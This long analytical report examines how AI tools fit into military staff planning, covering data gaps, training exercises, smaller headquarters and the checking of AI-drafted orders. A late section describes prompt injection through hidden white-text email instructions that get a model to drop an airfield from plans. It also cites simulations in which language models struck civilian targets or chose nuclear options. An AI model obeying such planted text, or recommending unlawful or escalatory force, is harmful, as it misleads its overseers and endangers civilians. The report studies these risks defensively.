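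Governments can also limit what their forces do, for example by forbidding crews to land at night. NATO calls these limits national caveats. A scheduling program can handle them easily, since a caveat rules out some pairings of load and aircraft. But planners have to enter the caveats first, and a government may not decide whether to impose one until a specific case arises.

Separate national networks slow the exchange of data, even when it is releasable. NATO's effort to connect them grew out of problems in Afghanistan. After a decade of this work, Lubecke described its progress as incremental and "really hard".

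Language was another obstacle at the exercise in Germany. Software can translate a report, but the same word may mean different things to different staffs. SHAPE's civil-military branch used a colour scale for severity without defining where green ended and yellow began. A program that combined several countries' "yellow" ratings would produce a map with no clear meaning. Software can handle units of measurement more reliably because the conversions never change. A keynote at ICORES (2026), an operations research conference, described analysts converting litres and gallons by hand in Excel.

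*Interoperable Framework for Distributed Coalition Planning* (2012) proposed converting TOPFAS plans into a common model so that another country's planning tool could use them without changing their meaning. The model was written in a restricted form of English that both people and computers could read. The researchers had taken only the first steps, with one simple plan.

Companies now offer a shared platform instead. In *Onebrief Selected for NATO's Decision Superiority Challenge* (Lackey, 2026), Onebrief's chief operating officer argues that allies without a shared platform often plan separately for the same goal. A shared platform would remove the need to convert between formats, but C's government would still have to release its two flights.

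### Does software favour one way of thinking?

Users of a shared platform also need to agree on what belongs in a plan. In *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sookermany and Slensvik (2026) argue that AI strengthens whichever tradition already shapes the planning process. They write that in most Western staffs this is the Anglo-American tradition, which is built around the centre of gravity, the main source of strength an actor relies on to achieve its goal.

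Under NATO doctrine, planners analyse an enemy's centre of gravity by listing what it must be able to do and then what it needs for that. If the centre of gravity is a military task force, for example, it might have to defend an area, which requires a working command system. If NATO can jam that system, the system is a critical vulnerability. The analysis produces a chain of linked items, which suits a database and software that looks for patterns.

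Other traditions are harder to fit into the fixed fields of planning software. In German military thought, commanders use their judgement to create the decisive focus as the battle develops, and subordinates use their initiative within the commander's intent. Soviet planners aimed to put the enemy's whole system under sustained pressure through large operations coordinated across great distances. Chinese doctrine also aims to disrupt the opponent's whole system. If a program requires planners to enter one centre of gravity, they will enter one, even when the enemy could lose it and keep fighting.

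Sookermany and Slensvik, who teach at Norway's staff college, base their concern partly on planning exercises. Student teams that followed the standard procedure often quickly arrived at similar centres of gravity and courses of action. Teams that spent longer asking what kept the adversary fighting, or how its leaders viewed risk, reached markedly different conclusions. The article does not give the number of teams, establish that the different conclusions were better, or compare teams with and without AI.

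Marco Lyons makes the opposing case in an earlier article, which prompted Sookermany and Slensvik's. By their account, Lyons blames poor campaign plans on a weak grasp of established concepts and recommends better education, harder war games and better tools. A common vocabulary is especially valuable in a headquarters whose officers trained in a dozen countries. Sookermany and Slensvik accept that planning without shared frameworks tends to produce confusion.

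NATO's doctrine is also less rigid than the criticism might suggest, since it states several times that planners may use methods other than its table for analysing centres of gravity. A language model is more flexible still, because a planner can ask it to analyse the same enemy in Soviet terms. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to software with compulsory fields or a fixed score. A staff college could test it by giving the same problem to teams using different templates.

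### What Chinese documents show

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes some of its requests to suppliers. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, published in February 2026, examined thousands of these from 2023 and 2024. It found requests for systems that would use public information to support strategic decisions, which are above the operational level, and for others that would support tactical decisions such as targeting, which are below it.

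A contract is stronger evidence than a request because a supplier has agreed to provide the product. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts in the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, 78 per cent of which won only one. The total covers every military use of AI, so it doesn't show how much the PLA spends on planning. It also doesn't show whether the products worked.

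Some of the documents that sound closest to command concern a narrower task than planning a campaign. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a system that would use DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to command groups of unmanned vehicles. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and procurement records, including some on real-time decision support in battle, but could not establish whether all the products existed. The planning system from Zhengzhou University is a laboratory result.

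*Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, The Decoder's summary of the CSET research, makes the strongest claim of actual use. It reports that Chinese officers and soldiers already use AI to simulate battlefields and model enemy behaviour. This resembles the war-gaming step of planning, but it may be for training, and it is not evidence that a Chinese headquarters has written a campaign plan with AI.

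CSET finds that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. According to The Decoder, China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and fear that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. They also want software to compensate for the PLA's limited combat experience.

Others share China's aim. De Martin and colleagues name a lack of specialists as one of the main problems in NATO's civil-military work and recommend trials of AI. Software can make up for some kinds of inexperience, as the best tools did with the unfamiliar rules at Nellis. But experienced officers also notice when an option would fail even though it meets every listed rule, for example because the only road to the port floods every spring. War on the Rocks advises the United States not to copy the Chinese approach, partly because a staff that cannot question its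 software is easier to deceive.

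## Missing data, training and the organisation of the staff

Tens of thousands of people at US and NATO commands have accounts on planning software, but there are few public examples of a staff using it to write a plan. Some critics blame the software, which until recently could not reliably calculate travel times. Others blame missing data, because the facts a program needs are in files it cannot access. Still others blame headquarters that bought new tools but kept working as before. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, so it matters which is right.

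### What a headquarters does not know about its own forces

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who mainly blame missing data about friendly forces, write that over the past 20 years the Pentagon has become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of its own units in near real time, but has made little progress with routine facts, such as which trucks have drivers, which aircraft work and how much ammunition a depot holds. Transport companies and ground crews keep these facts in their own spreadsheets and notebooks and regard them as administrative records.

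Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a target that requires four long-range missiles that pilots need a special qualification to use. A squadron has two F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles, and two pilots are free to fly. Only the squadron knows whether those pilots are currently qualified, and the scheduling program can't take this into account unless someone has entered it in the shared data.

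Some missions need two pilots who both hold a particular qualification. If 80 per cent of the squadron's pilots hold it and the program picks two without checking, both will be qualified about 64 per cent of the time, so more than a third of such missions would have to change at the last minute. Planners could telephone the squadron first, but at five minutes a call, checking 300 missions would take 25 hours of staff time, which would use up much of the time a faster scheduler saves.

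The same gap can spoil a choice between courses of action. Suppose the air-only evacuation relies on six crews each making two trips a day, or twelve flights a day. If only four crews are qualified to land on a damaged runway, there are eight flights a day, which carry 720 people. The last civilians then leave on day 13, three days after the deadline, instead of on day 9. The option should fail the basic tests in the third planning step, but the planning team has no reason to doubt it.

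Units keep such records to themselves because they worry that outsiders will misread the figures, overlook their limits or find mistakes in them. For example, an aircraft listed as "available" might be fit for a cargo run but not for combat. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider these worries reasonable, but want the data's owners to help decide how a shared system uses it rather than restrict access. Combined readiness records are also a security risk.

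A Pentagon strategy review called for common data standards 20 years ago, and a deputy secretary issued further guidance on sharing data in 2021. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department's AI office to enforce its data-sharing rules. He also told every part of the department to keep a catalogue of its data at all levels of classification, including how to access them. A planner could use the catalogue to find the squadron's list of qualified pilots, but somebody at the squadron would still have to keep the list up to date.

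Classification is another barrier. The pilot's qualification may be unclassified while the mission that depends on it is secret, so someone has to copy the information from one network to the other. Canter expects AI tools to spread faster on unclassified networks than on classified ones. He also warns that teams that depend on one another may end up working at different paces if they automate at different speeds. Supply officers on an unclassified network might revise a transport plan in an hour, then wait until the next day for others to update the secret part.

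### A planning step for data

Planning manuals do little to make staffs look for these gaps. Hurley and Greene found no step, annex or other product in the joint planning process for identifying data sources or requesting automatic updates. The Army's mission analysis includes an information collection plan, but it mainly directs reconnaissance and intelligence gathering.

They propose three linked documents. Before any mission arrives, the staff prepares a data collection template, which lists the questions it usually has to answer and the systems that hold the answers. During mission analysis, it writes a data collection plan that compares the data it needs with the data it has. The template then becomes a data collection matrix, which shows where each fact comes from and how often it changes. The plan and the matrix go into the finished order as an appendix. For the earthquake, part of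 an invented matrix might look like this:

| Question | Who has the answer | Present form | Update needed | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the runway open? | Engineers at the airport | Telephone calls | Hourly | Introduce a standard report |
| Which crews can land on it? | The flying squadron | Local spreadsheet | Daily | Connect the file to the plan |
| How much fuel is there? | The depot | Stock database | After each delivery | Link to the database |
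| How many people are injured? | Hospitals and embassies | Emails | Every six hours | Agree on one form |

If nobody can supply a fact, the staff treats the gap as a question to pursue. The most serious gaps may go on the commander's list of critical information requirements.

Hurley and Greene also want "data operators" to work beside the staff's specialists. A data operator knows how to connect and clean the squadron's file, while an air planner knows that a qualification that expires before Friday is no use for a Friday flight. Hurley and Greene advise starting with routine reports on personnel and supplies, because a program can combine these easily once every unit uses the same format.

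Nobody has published a trial of the proposal, which would add work to what is already the most laborious part of planning. In a crisis, a staff might skip it unless the template was ready beforehand. The lack of a step in doctrine is also a weak explanation for why the connection is missing. Transportation Command's analysts could build their tools during the war with Iran without waiting for a new manual because much of the data was already in Maven.

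### The Marine Corps exercises of 2024–25

Missing data is a less convincing explanation when a tool goes unused in a classroom, where the scenario normally comes with its own documents. The Marine Corps Command and Staff College held five planning exercises in the 2024–25 academic year and, in four of them, gave a small number of students a tool that could run different language models. Chapa, a faculty member, and Cantu, a graduate, drew on student surveys and the vendor's records of how often people used the tool.

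Students used the tool most in mission analysis and less in later steps. Chapa and Cantu connect this with the divergent thinking that mission analysis calls for. A simpler explanation is that mission analysis involves a lot of reading, which language models are good at. The exercises cannot separate the two explanations because mission analysis involves both kinds of work.

The students who kept using the tool in later steps reported better answers. They may have become more skilled, but as Chapa and Cantu acknowledge, they may also have been an unusual group. Suppose ten students rate the answers out of ten. Four give an 8 and six give a 4, so the average is 5.6. If the six who gave a 4 stop using the tool, the average rises to 8 although no answer has improved.

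Students also used the tool more often when working outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer was much keener to use it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner. Teams were small in the early exercises, so many students had to do unfamiliar jobs. The last exercise had much larger staffs, so more students worked in their own fields, and they often found that the tool gave them information they already had. But by then they also had more colleagues to ask and most of a year's practice in planning, either of which could have reduced their need for the tool.

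Officers who use a model mainly for unfamiliar subjects get the most help from it, but they are also the least likely to notice when it is wrong. An expert who finds most of its answers redundant may be the only person present who can recognise a false one.

Many students began with enthusiasm but became frustrated when they could not get a useful product out of the tool. They also tended to ask one another rather than the tool, which was often sensible because a colleague knows what the team has already ruled out and can say how sure they are. The conversation also keeps other team members informed, unlike a private exchange with a chatbot.

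These findings are useful observations, but Chapa and Cantu give no figures for the number of students, the survey answers or the amount of use. A survey records what students thought of an answer, which may differ from its effect on the plan. Usage counts can also mislead, because one frustrated officer may ask 20 questions, while a single good question may produce a timeline that the whole team uses. The college did not compare the plans of teams with and without the tool, and it judged success by what students learned about using AI.

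### Training and changes to the planning team

Chapa and Cantu recommend preparing prompts before an exercise and using the tool at fixed checkpoints in the team's work, such as initial mission analysis, comparing courses of action and assessing risk. At each checkpoint, planners would compare their own analysis with the model's. In the earthquake plan, they might use a prepared prompt to ask the model which assumptions would make the air-only option fail, then discuss the answer before the war game.

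Planners would have to finish their own analysis first, to avoid the anchoring seen in the Army War College's Pacific war game. Canter likewise wants staff officers to define the problem themselves before they turn to AI. A compulsory checkpoint could become a formality if somebody pastes in an answer that nobody discusses. A team leader could guard against this by asking what the comparison changed.

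Chapa and Cantu suggest training a few people well and having them coach the rest during realistic exercises. Canter would teach all staff officers the basics of how models work and fail, and add specialists who can explain the technology to the general staff. Collins (2026), in *Army Intelligence’s CAIO Talks Military AI Workforce Gaps*, reports that Mario Roberts, the AI chief of Army Intelligence, said in September that the workforce still had skills gaps.

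Training people to use a tool does not settle which work they should give it. Canter answers that question for each of the five stages of Pentagon staff work:

| Stage | Work for software | Work for people |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Start predictable tasks on time; ask leaders for missing details | Take responsibility for the task |
| Assignment | Find the right office from organisation charts and regulations | Settle cases that fit no office |
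| Analysis | Break down a problem that an officer has defined; argue against the plan | Define the problem |
| Deliverable | Write drafts and adapt them to the reader | Judge whether the proposal is practical |
| Implementation | Collect updates and write progress reports | Persuade others to act |

He thinks software would improve assignment most reliably and that analysis is the riskiest stage to automate. Software could also let stages overlap. For example, one agent might warn affected offices about a task while another is still checking whether it is feasible.

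Canter would even consider letting a system leave some offices out when delay would do more harm than incomplete advice. For such decisions he prefers older software that follows human-written rules, so that someone can trace why it skipped an office. In the evacuation, the system might skip an office that usually adds only delay but is the one that knows the port is too shallow.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that staffs are unlikely to adopt a decision-support system unless it fits the procedures they already follow, but that most of the benefit comes from changing those procedures. A sensible approach is to begin with a familiar product, such as the morning update, and drop the slides once the commander is used to looking at the data directly. Several headquarters under three- and four-star officers already brief straight from Maven.

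Without such changes, a faster tool can give a staff more to read. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a staff-training exercise in which intelligence and executive summaries, which had rarely exceeded three pages, grew to an average of 20 when the staff used a language model. The longer versions included useful additions, such as updates to the commander's intent. But if eight sections each sent 20 pages, a commander reading at two minutes a page would need over five hours, compared with 48 minutes if each sent three.

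The staff in that exercise also fed the model's summaries back into it. By the third day, the model was projecting the enemy's order of march and likely objectives five days ahead. The article presents this as the exercise's most significant discovery. Reusing the summaries also carries a risk, because a mistake in one day's summary becomes source material the next day.

### The case for a smaller headquarters

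If software takes over much of the work of collecting and summarising information, a headquarters may need fewer people. In the War on the Rocks article *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) argue that it should make its deepest cuts among those who produce information and keep those with the experience to challenge it. They would begin with running estimates because sections spend so many hours updating them. They think that giving every section an AI assistant without changing the organisation chart would miss the larger opportunity.

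Richards and Arrington argue, in part, that each new specialty, such as cyber or space, brings expertise but also has to coordinate its work with everyone else's. Six sections have 15 possible pairs, while 12 have 66. Not every pair needs to talk every day, but doubling the number of sections can more than quadruple the connections somebody has to manage. Richards and Arrington see this problem most clearly at combatant commands.

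The other reason for a smaller staff is survival. A large headquarters needs many vehicles, generators and radios, and an enemy can locate it by its electronic emissions. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025) includes an image of the emissions from a brigade training at Fort Irwin, in which the command posts stand out in bright red. A smaller staff can split up and move more easily. The Army is already redesigning its command posts to do this, partly because of how Ukrainian forces avoid drones and long-range fire. This argument applies more to a headquarters in the field than to a combatant command in permanent buildings, although long-range missiles threaten those too.

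*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a July 2025 CSIS report by Jensen and Strohmeyer, goes further and calls for replacing a staff structure that dates back to Napoleon. They compared three designs for AI-enabled staffs and judged the one they call "Adaptive" the most effective and resilient. They also conclude that smaller staffs produce better options faster. Other researchers have good reason to repeat the comparison, because the Pentagon's AI office paid for the research and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, which sells software for AI-enabled staffs.

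### What a smaller staff could lose

Spare people also keep a headquarters working when something goes wrong. If six sections each have one planner, and each planner has a 10 per cent chance of being out of action or out of contact, the chance that at least one section has no planner available is about 47 per cent. With two planners in each section, it falls to about 6 per cent. These figures assume that the losses are independent, which they wouldn't be if everyone sat in one building and a missile hit it. A headquarters therefore gains most from dispersal if it spreads out enough people to cover for one another.

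Losing the software may be as serious as losing people. Jensen and Strohmeyer want officers to be able to take over if the networks fail, but a small staff may not have enough people to do so. If the AI agents had failed at the start of the mission analysis trial at the Army's staff college, the two students using them would have needed about 35 hours to do the larger group's work by hand, assuming they had the necessary skills.

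Richards and Arrington warn that officers who stop planning without machines may lose the skill and be unable to plan when the network goes down or the data become unreliable. Wilcox and Metcalf are concerned that routinely handing over thinking to machines will weaken judgement that takes a career to build. They advise planners to stop using AI whenever it reduces their understanding of the plan, and to work without it until that understanding returns. They also want staffs to use training to push models until they fail, so that officers have seen the failures before an operation.

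In the longer term, cutting junior posts reduces the supply of experienced officers that a staff needs. An officer who has never built a fuel estimate may struggle to see what is missing from one. If software does this work in daily operations, staff colleges and exercises will have to provide the practice.

Wilcox and Metcalf think it is too early to reorganise staffs around AI agents, given the errors they saw in their war games. The language model had trouble with geography and calculation, and could not reliably recall earlier material that no longer fitted in its context window. Richards and Arrington would test a new staff design at one chosen headquarters before extending it. A convincing test would involve cutting the network without warning halfway through planning, to see whether the smaller staff could still finish the order.

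### Weak software, missing data or an unchanged staff

The case against the software was strong in 2025, when the US Army War College's tool ran on GPT-4o, but it has weakened since. The college later gave ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 the oral examination its students take, and no faculty panelist failed any of them. Developers have since released stronger models. The examination tests strategic reasoning, so it does not show that a model can find the right landing slot. But if officers still do not use these models for reading and drafting, a lack of ability is no longer a good explanation.

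Missing data is the best explanation for the failures of scheduling and supply tools. No program, however capable, can work out from an aircraft list which pilots are qualified. The Nellis sprints fit this explanation but don't prove it. The best result came from a company that had cleaned its data first, but the companies also had a narrow problem and a team organised around solving it.

The Marine exercises point more towards training and organisation. The students had a tool and a scenario, but they lacked practice and had no set way of using the tool as a team. At Fort Polk, by contrast, the brigade in the Modern War Institute account built its drafting around a planning discussion that officers would have held anyway. The two groups differed in too many other ways for a fair comparison, including their tools, tasks and the pressure they were under.

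The XVIII Airborne Corps' first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but by 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting. In those two years software engineers worked alongside the soldiers who used it, so the program, its data and the corps' procedures improved together. As a result, nobody can now say how much of the gain came from each.

A controlled trial could separate the effects of the model, the data, and the training and organisation of the staff. It would compare an older model with a current one, ordinary unit files with clean, connected data, and the usual staff organisation with one that has trained coaches and fixed checkpoints. Testing every combination would require eight groups, with several teams in each. All eight are needed because the improvements may depend on one another. If a better model alone saved one hour, clean data alone saved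 two, and both together saved ten, funding only one of them would be a mistake.

According to Breaking Defense (2024), the Pentagon ran a single-blind test with several combatant commands in which one team of staff officers used an AI tool for logistics and another worked in the traditional way. The test was part of the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series that connects commands around the world. A third team with the same connected data but no AI would have shown how much of any difference came from the data.

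Commands could also collect evidence more easily during ordinary work. Each time planners gave up on a tool, they could record whether the answer was wrong, a fact was missing, they didn't know how to ask, or a colleague was quicker. If most of the entries at an air operations centre were about missing facts, the centre should spend its money on connecting squadron records. If most of a planning team's entries were about colleagues being quicker, the team should change how it works before buying another model.

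## Checking plans that software has drafted

When a staff uses a language model, its officers write less and spend more time judging text they did not write. Suppose an officer prepares the evacuation's fuel annex by hand. The officer looks up the airport's stock, finds that two reports disagree, calls the depot and learns that one of its tanks has cracked. When the officer then writes that 310 tonnes are available, they know where the figure came from and how far to trust it. A model working from the depot's database might write "400 tonnes are available" just as clearly, and a reviewer would have no reason to call the depot.

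Omissions are also harder to notice when reviewing a plan than when writing one. An officer who lists everything that burns fuel will eventually reach the ambulances, but someone reading a table of aircraft and generators may never think of them. A second reader can catch mistakes that the author misses, because authors tend to see what they meant to write. But with a human draft, the reviewer can also ask the author why a number is there.

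In their Modern War Institute article, Lajeunesse and colleagues call polished but wrong output "hidden confidence". Richards and Arrington argue in War on the Rocks that better models may make this problem harder to manage, because more coherent writing can hide a weak assumption behind persuasive reasoning.

### Automation bias and cognitive offloading

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. A person who acts on wrong advice, for example by scheduling flights on fuel that does not exist, makes an error of commission. A person who fails to act because the software gave no warning makes an error of omission.

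Cognitive offloading is a broader concept: using something outside one's own head to reduce mental work. People do it when they count on their fingers or set a calendar reminder, and commanders do it when they rely on a staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite studies in which people who offloaded more to AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. These are correlations, so it may be that weaker critical thinkers rely on the tools more. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also worry that officers, who have learned to double-check information, will stop doing so if they believe the software "already cross-checks everything".

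The best experiment on military personnel is in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, taken from the nine-country survey of 9,000 adults in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They gave an answer, received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, and also varied whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

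In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to determine the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the public 9 per cent. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes towards AI and experience with it.

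Kahn and colleagues did not assign anyone to receive West Point's training, so the training may not explain the cadets' results. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers. The adjustment for practice scores reduces this problem but does not remove every difference between the groups.

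People can also trust software too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under stress.

In the experiment, cadets kept their first answer despite correct advice in 44.4 per cent of the easier AI rounds, and the public did so in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably overstate distrust of the AI. The cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, close to the 524 that the design would produce if every easier AI round counted, so it seems to include rounds in which the first answer was already right.

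The participants in this experiment had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, while someone reviewing a plan sees the machine's answer first and may never form a separate one. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission. It is good evidence that susceptibility varies between groups, but it cannot be used to estimate how many mistakes a planning staff would miss in an order.

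### How many errors get through

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the reviewers. Suppose a draft order contains 200 facts that someone can check, 1 per cent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the errors. The draft then has two errors on average, and 0.2 of an error survives. Each fact has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong and staying wrong, so the chance that at least one error survives is

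1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.10)²⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

If comparing one fact with its source takes three minutes, the whole check takes ten hours of staff time. Reviewers with less time have to leave some facts unchecked:

| Review time | Facts checked | Errors left on average | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 200 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 5 hours | 100 | 1.1 | 67% |
| 2.5 hours | 50 | 1.55 | 79% |
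| None | 0 | 2 | 87% |

Halving the checking time nearly quadruples the risk, but a hurried staff can reduce it by choosing which facts to check. Suppose 50 of the 200 facts could get someone killed if wrong, such as the aircraft's load limits and the number of patients who need oxygen. Reviewers who spend their 2.5 hours on those 50 leave a 5 per cent chance that a dangerous error remains, compared with about 32 per cent if they check 50 facts at random.

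The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but often they are not. A model that misreads one table may get 20 figures wrong. If one draft in ten has 20 errors and the others have none, the average is still two per draft. The chance that an order goes out with a mistake falls to about 9 per cent, but a bad draft keeps two errors on average after review. In practice, a reviewer who found several wrong figures from the same table would probably recheck the rest.

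A second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because the same plausible figure can fool both reviewers. If each independently catches 90 per cent of errors, adding the second reduces the risk that an error remains in the plan from 18 to 2 per cent. If the second catches only half of what the first missed, the risk falls to 9.5 per cent.

Better software can also make reviewers less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with tools that were always highly accurate than with tools whose accuracy varied. Suppose a new model gets 0.2 per cent of facts wrong instead of 1 per cent, but the reviewers relax and catch only half of the errors instead of nine in ten. After review, 0.1 per cent of the facts are still wrong, the same as before.

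### Hidden assumptions and deceptive inputs

Even a perfect check of those 200 facts would not find every problem. A draft might say that 40 buses will carry 2,000 people a day from the stadium to the beach where the landing craft arrive. The number of buses, the seats and the distance may all be right, but the drivers may have lost their homes in the earthquake and not come to work. Richards and Arrington report that at Nellis it took experienced operators to catch the hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the software's options unworkable. To find such an assumption, a reviewer has to ask what must be true for each task to succeed, which means doing part of the planning again.

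A drafted plan can also contain errors from bad data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe an image-recognition program that was trained on pictures of Europe in winter and then has to find tanks in a desert. Such programs can give a wrong answer with high confidence.

An opponent can cause the same problem on purpose, without breaking into the software. Richards and Arrington cite decoy formations and false radio signals, and warn that a headquarters with too few analysts may become very efficient at processing corrupted information. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document the model will read. An email in the evacuation files might contain a line in white text telling the model to leave a certain airfield out of every list.

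*WARBENCH* measured how missing or conflicting information affects models' decisions. It gave nine models 136 battlefield problems based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and scored their decisions from 0 to 1. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84 with complete information. Its score fell to 0.74 when the researchers removed 40 per cent of the information, and to 0.48 when they instead replaced 40 per cent with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources.

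The models tended to follow one of the conflicting reports and ignore the others. When a lot of information was missing, they often relied on what remained, such as a comparison of troop numbers. A reviewer who saw only the recommendation would not know that the reports conflicted.

Three of the nine language models tested also did the scoring, using checklists written by military lawyers. Small differences between models may therefore be unreliable, but the drop from 0.84 to 0.48 is large. The problems were tactical, and each answer came from a model working alone. A staff that still read the reports might notice the conflict before the model received them.

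### Unlawful and escalatory options

A draft can be accurate and workable and still propose something the staff must not do. Models generally answer direct questions about the rules correctly. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 mostly small or older models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on US documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent.

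Applying the rules inside a larger problem is harder. *WARBENCH* built legal dilemmas into its scenarios, such as a military target beside a hospital, and counted how often each recommendation respected the law:

| Models | Lawful recommendations |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85–92% |
| Three large open models | 75.6–82.2% |
| Three small models that run on a laptop | 31–38.5% |

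Most violations happened because the model did not detect that a legal limit applied. The small models' results matter because a headquarters cut off from the network may have no other models to use. Compressing these models to run faster made them even worse, and one fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent.

Other researchers have let models run whole simulated conflicts. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 crises with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each crisis, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. LLaMA-3.1 struck at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or refugee camp, in two thirds of its runs. GPT-4o did so in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. Estimated civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a railway station, rose from 16.5 in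 the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

Each run involved up to 252 choices, and LLaMA-3.1 chose to strike civilian targets in about 1.4 per cent of them on average. As with the 200 facts, a small error rate per decision leads to a high chance of at least one serious mistake over a whole run. But Drinkall acknowledges that half the actions on the list involved military force, which may have encouraged aggression.

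Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none made a concession or withdrew. Deadlines changed the results sharply. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 per cent of those with a time limit. Payne describes one model as passive without a deadline but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when time was about to run out. Planning guidance nearly always contains a deadline, so a staff should check whether the wording pushes the model towards force.

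*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest and most recent of these tests, put 151 nuclear-policy scenarios written by experts to eight models. The researchers varied the wording and the country the model was advising, asked every version five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The share of answers in which they chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM.

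When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff that asks only once gets one confident answer and no sign that another run might differ. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

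The answers also depended on the country. Nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of the gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. Still, if a staff uses a model to play the enemy in a war game, changing the model or the country could change the threat that the plan has to meet.

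None of these tests closely resembles staff work. In Drinkall's and Payne's simulations, the models acted as governments whose choices took effect at once. In a headquarters, a lawyer and a commander would read the option first, and few would approve a strike on a refugee camp because a draft suggested it. They would be more likely to miss a subtler error, such as a strike whose harm to civilians is slightly out of proportion to its military value. *WARBENCH* found that the strongest models' violations were mostly of this kind.

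The nuclear benchmark is closer in form because models must recommend from a fixed set of options, much as a commander compares courses of action. But the options do not include consulting allies or sending a private message. When the researchers let models reject the list, the models did so in 19 per cent of escalation answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions. Several of the researchers work for Scale AI.

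Jensen's, Drinkall's and Payne's tests also didn't compare the models with humans. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, from 2024, compared models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China without nuclear options. It found that models could be more aggressive than the experts, but it used much older models.

### Human staffs make mistakes too

It would be unfair to compare a machine's draft with a perfect order, because human staffs also make mistakes. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and in 2015 a US aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite both as errors that happened despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. They also expect decision-support systems to reduce the mistakes that come from copying figures between office files.

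A fair comparison therefore covers the whole process, from the source documents to the signed order. Suppose officers who copy 200 facts by hand get 2 per cent wrong, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of those errors. The chance that they miss at least one is 33 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the machine draft. But if reviewers catch only 75 per cent of the errors in the machine draft, because it reads well and none of them wrote it, the chance that they miss at least one rises to 39 per cent. With these numbers, the machine draft is safer only if reviewers catch more than 80 per cent of its errors.

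Nobody has published these rates for a planning staff, so we don't know which process is safer. The answer probably differs by task. Software that copies a date from one linked record into seven annexes will very likely make fewer mistakes than seven tired officers. The advantage is less certain when a model infers unstated tasks from an order.

The number of errors is also only part of the comparison. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that staffs understand the flaws of their current methods fairly well but still poorly understand those of the new systems. An experienced officer knows to look for last week's date in a copied table, but may not think to look for a phase line that the software invented.

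### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The best-supported safeguard is an interface that encourages users to question the software's output and verify it independently. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that such designs were the most effective. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A generated justification of the software's answer is therefore a poor substitute for checking that answer.

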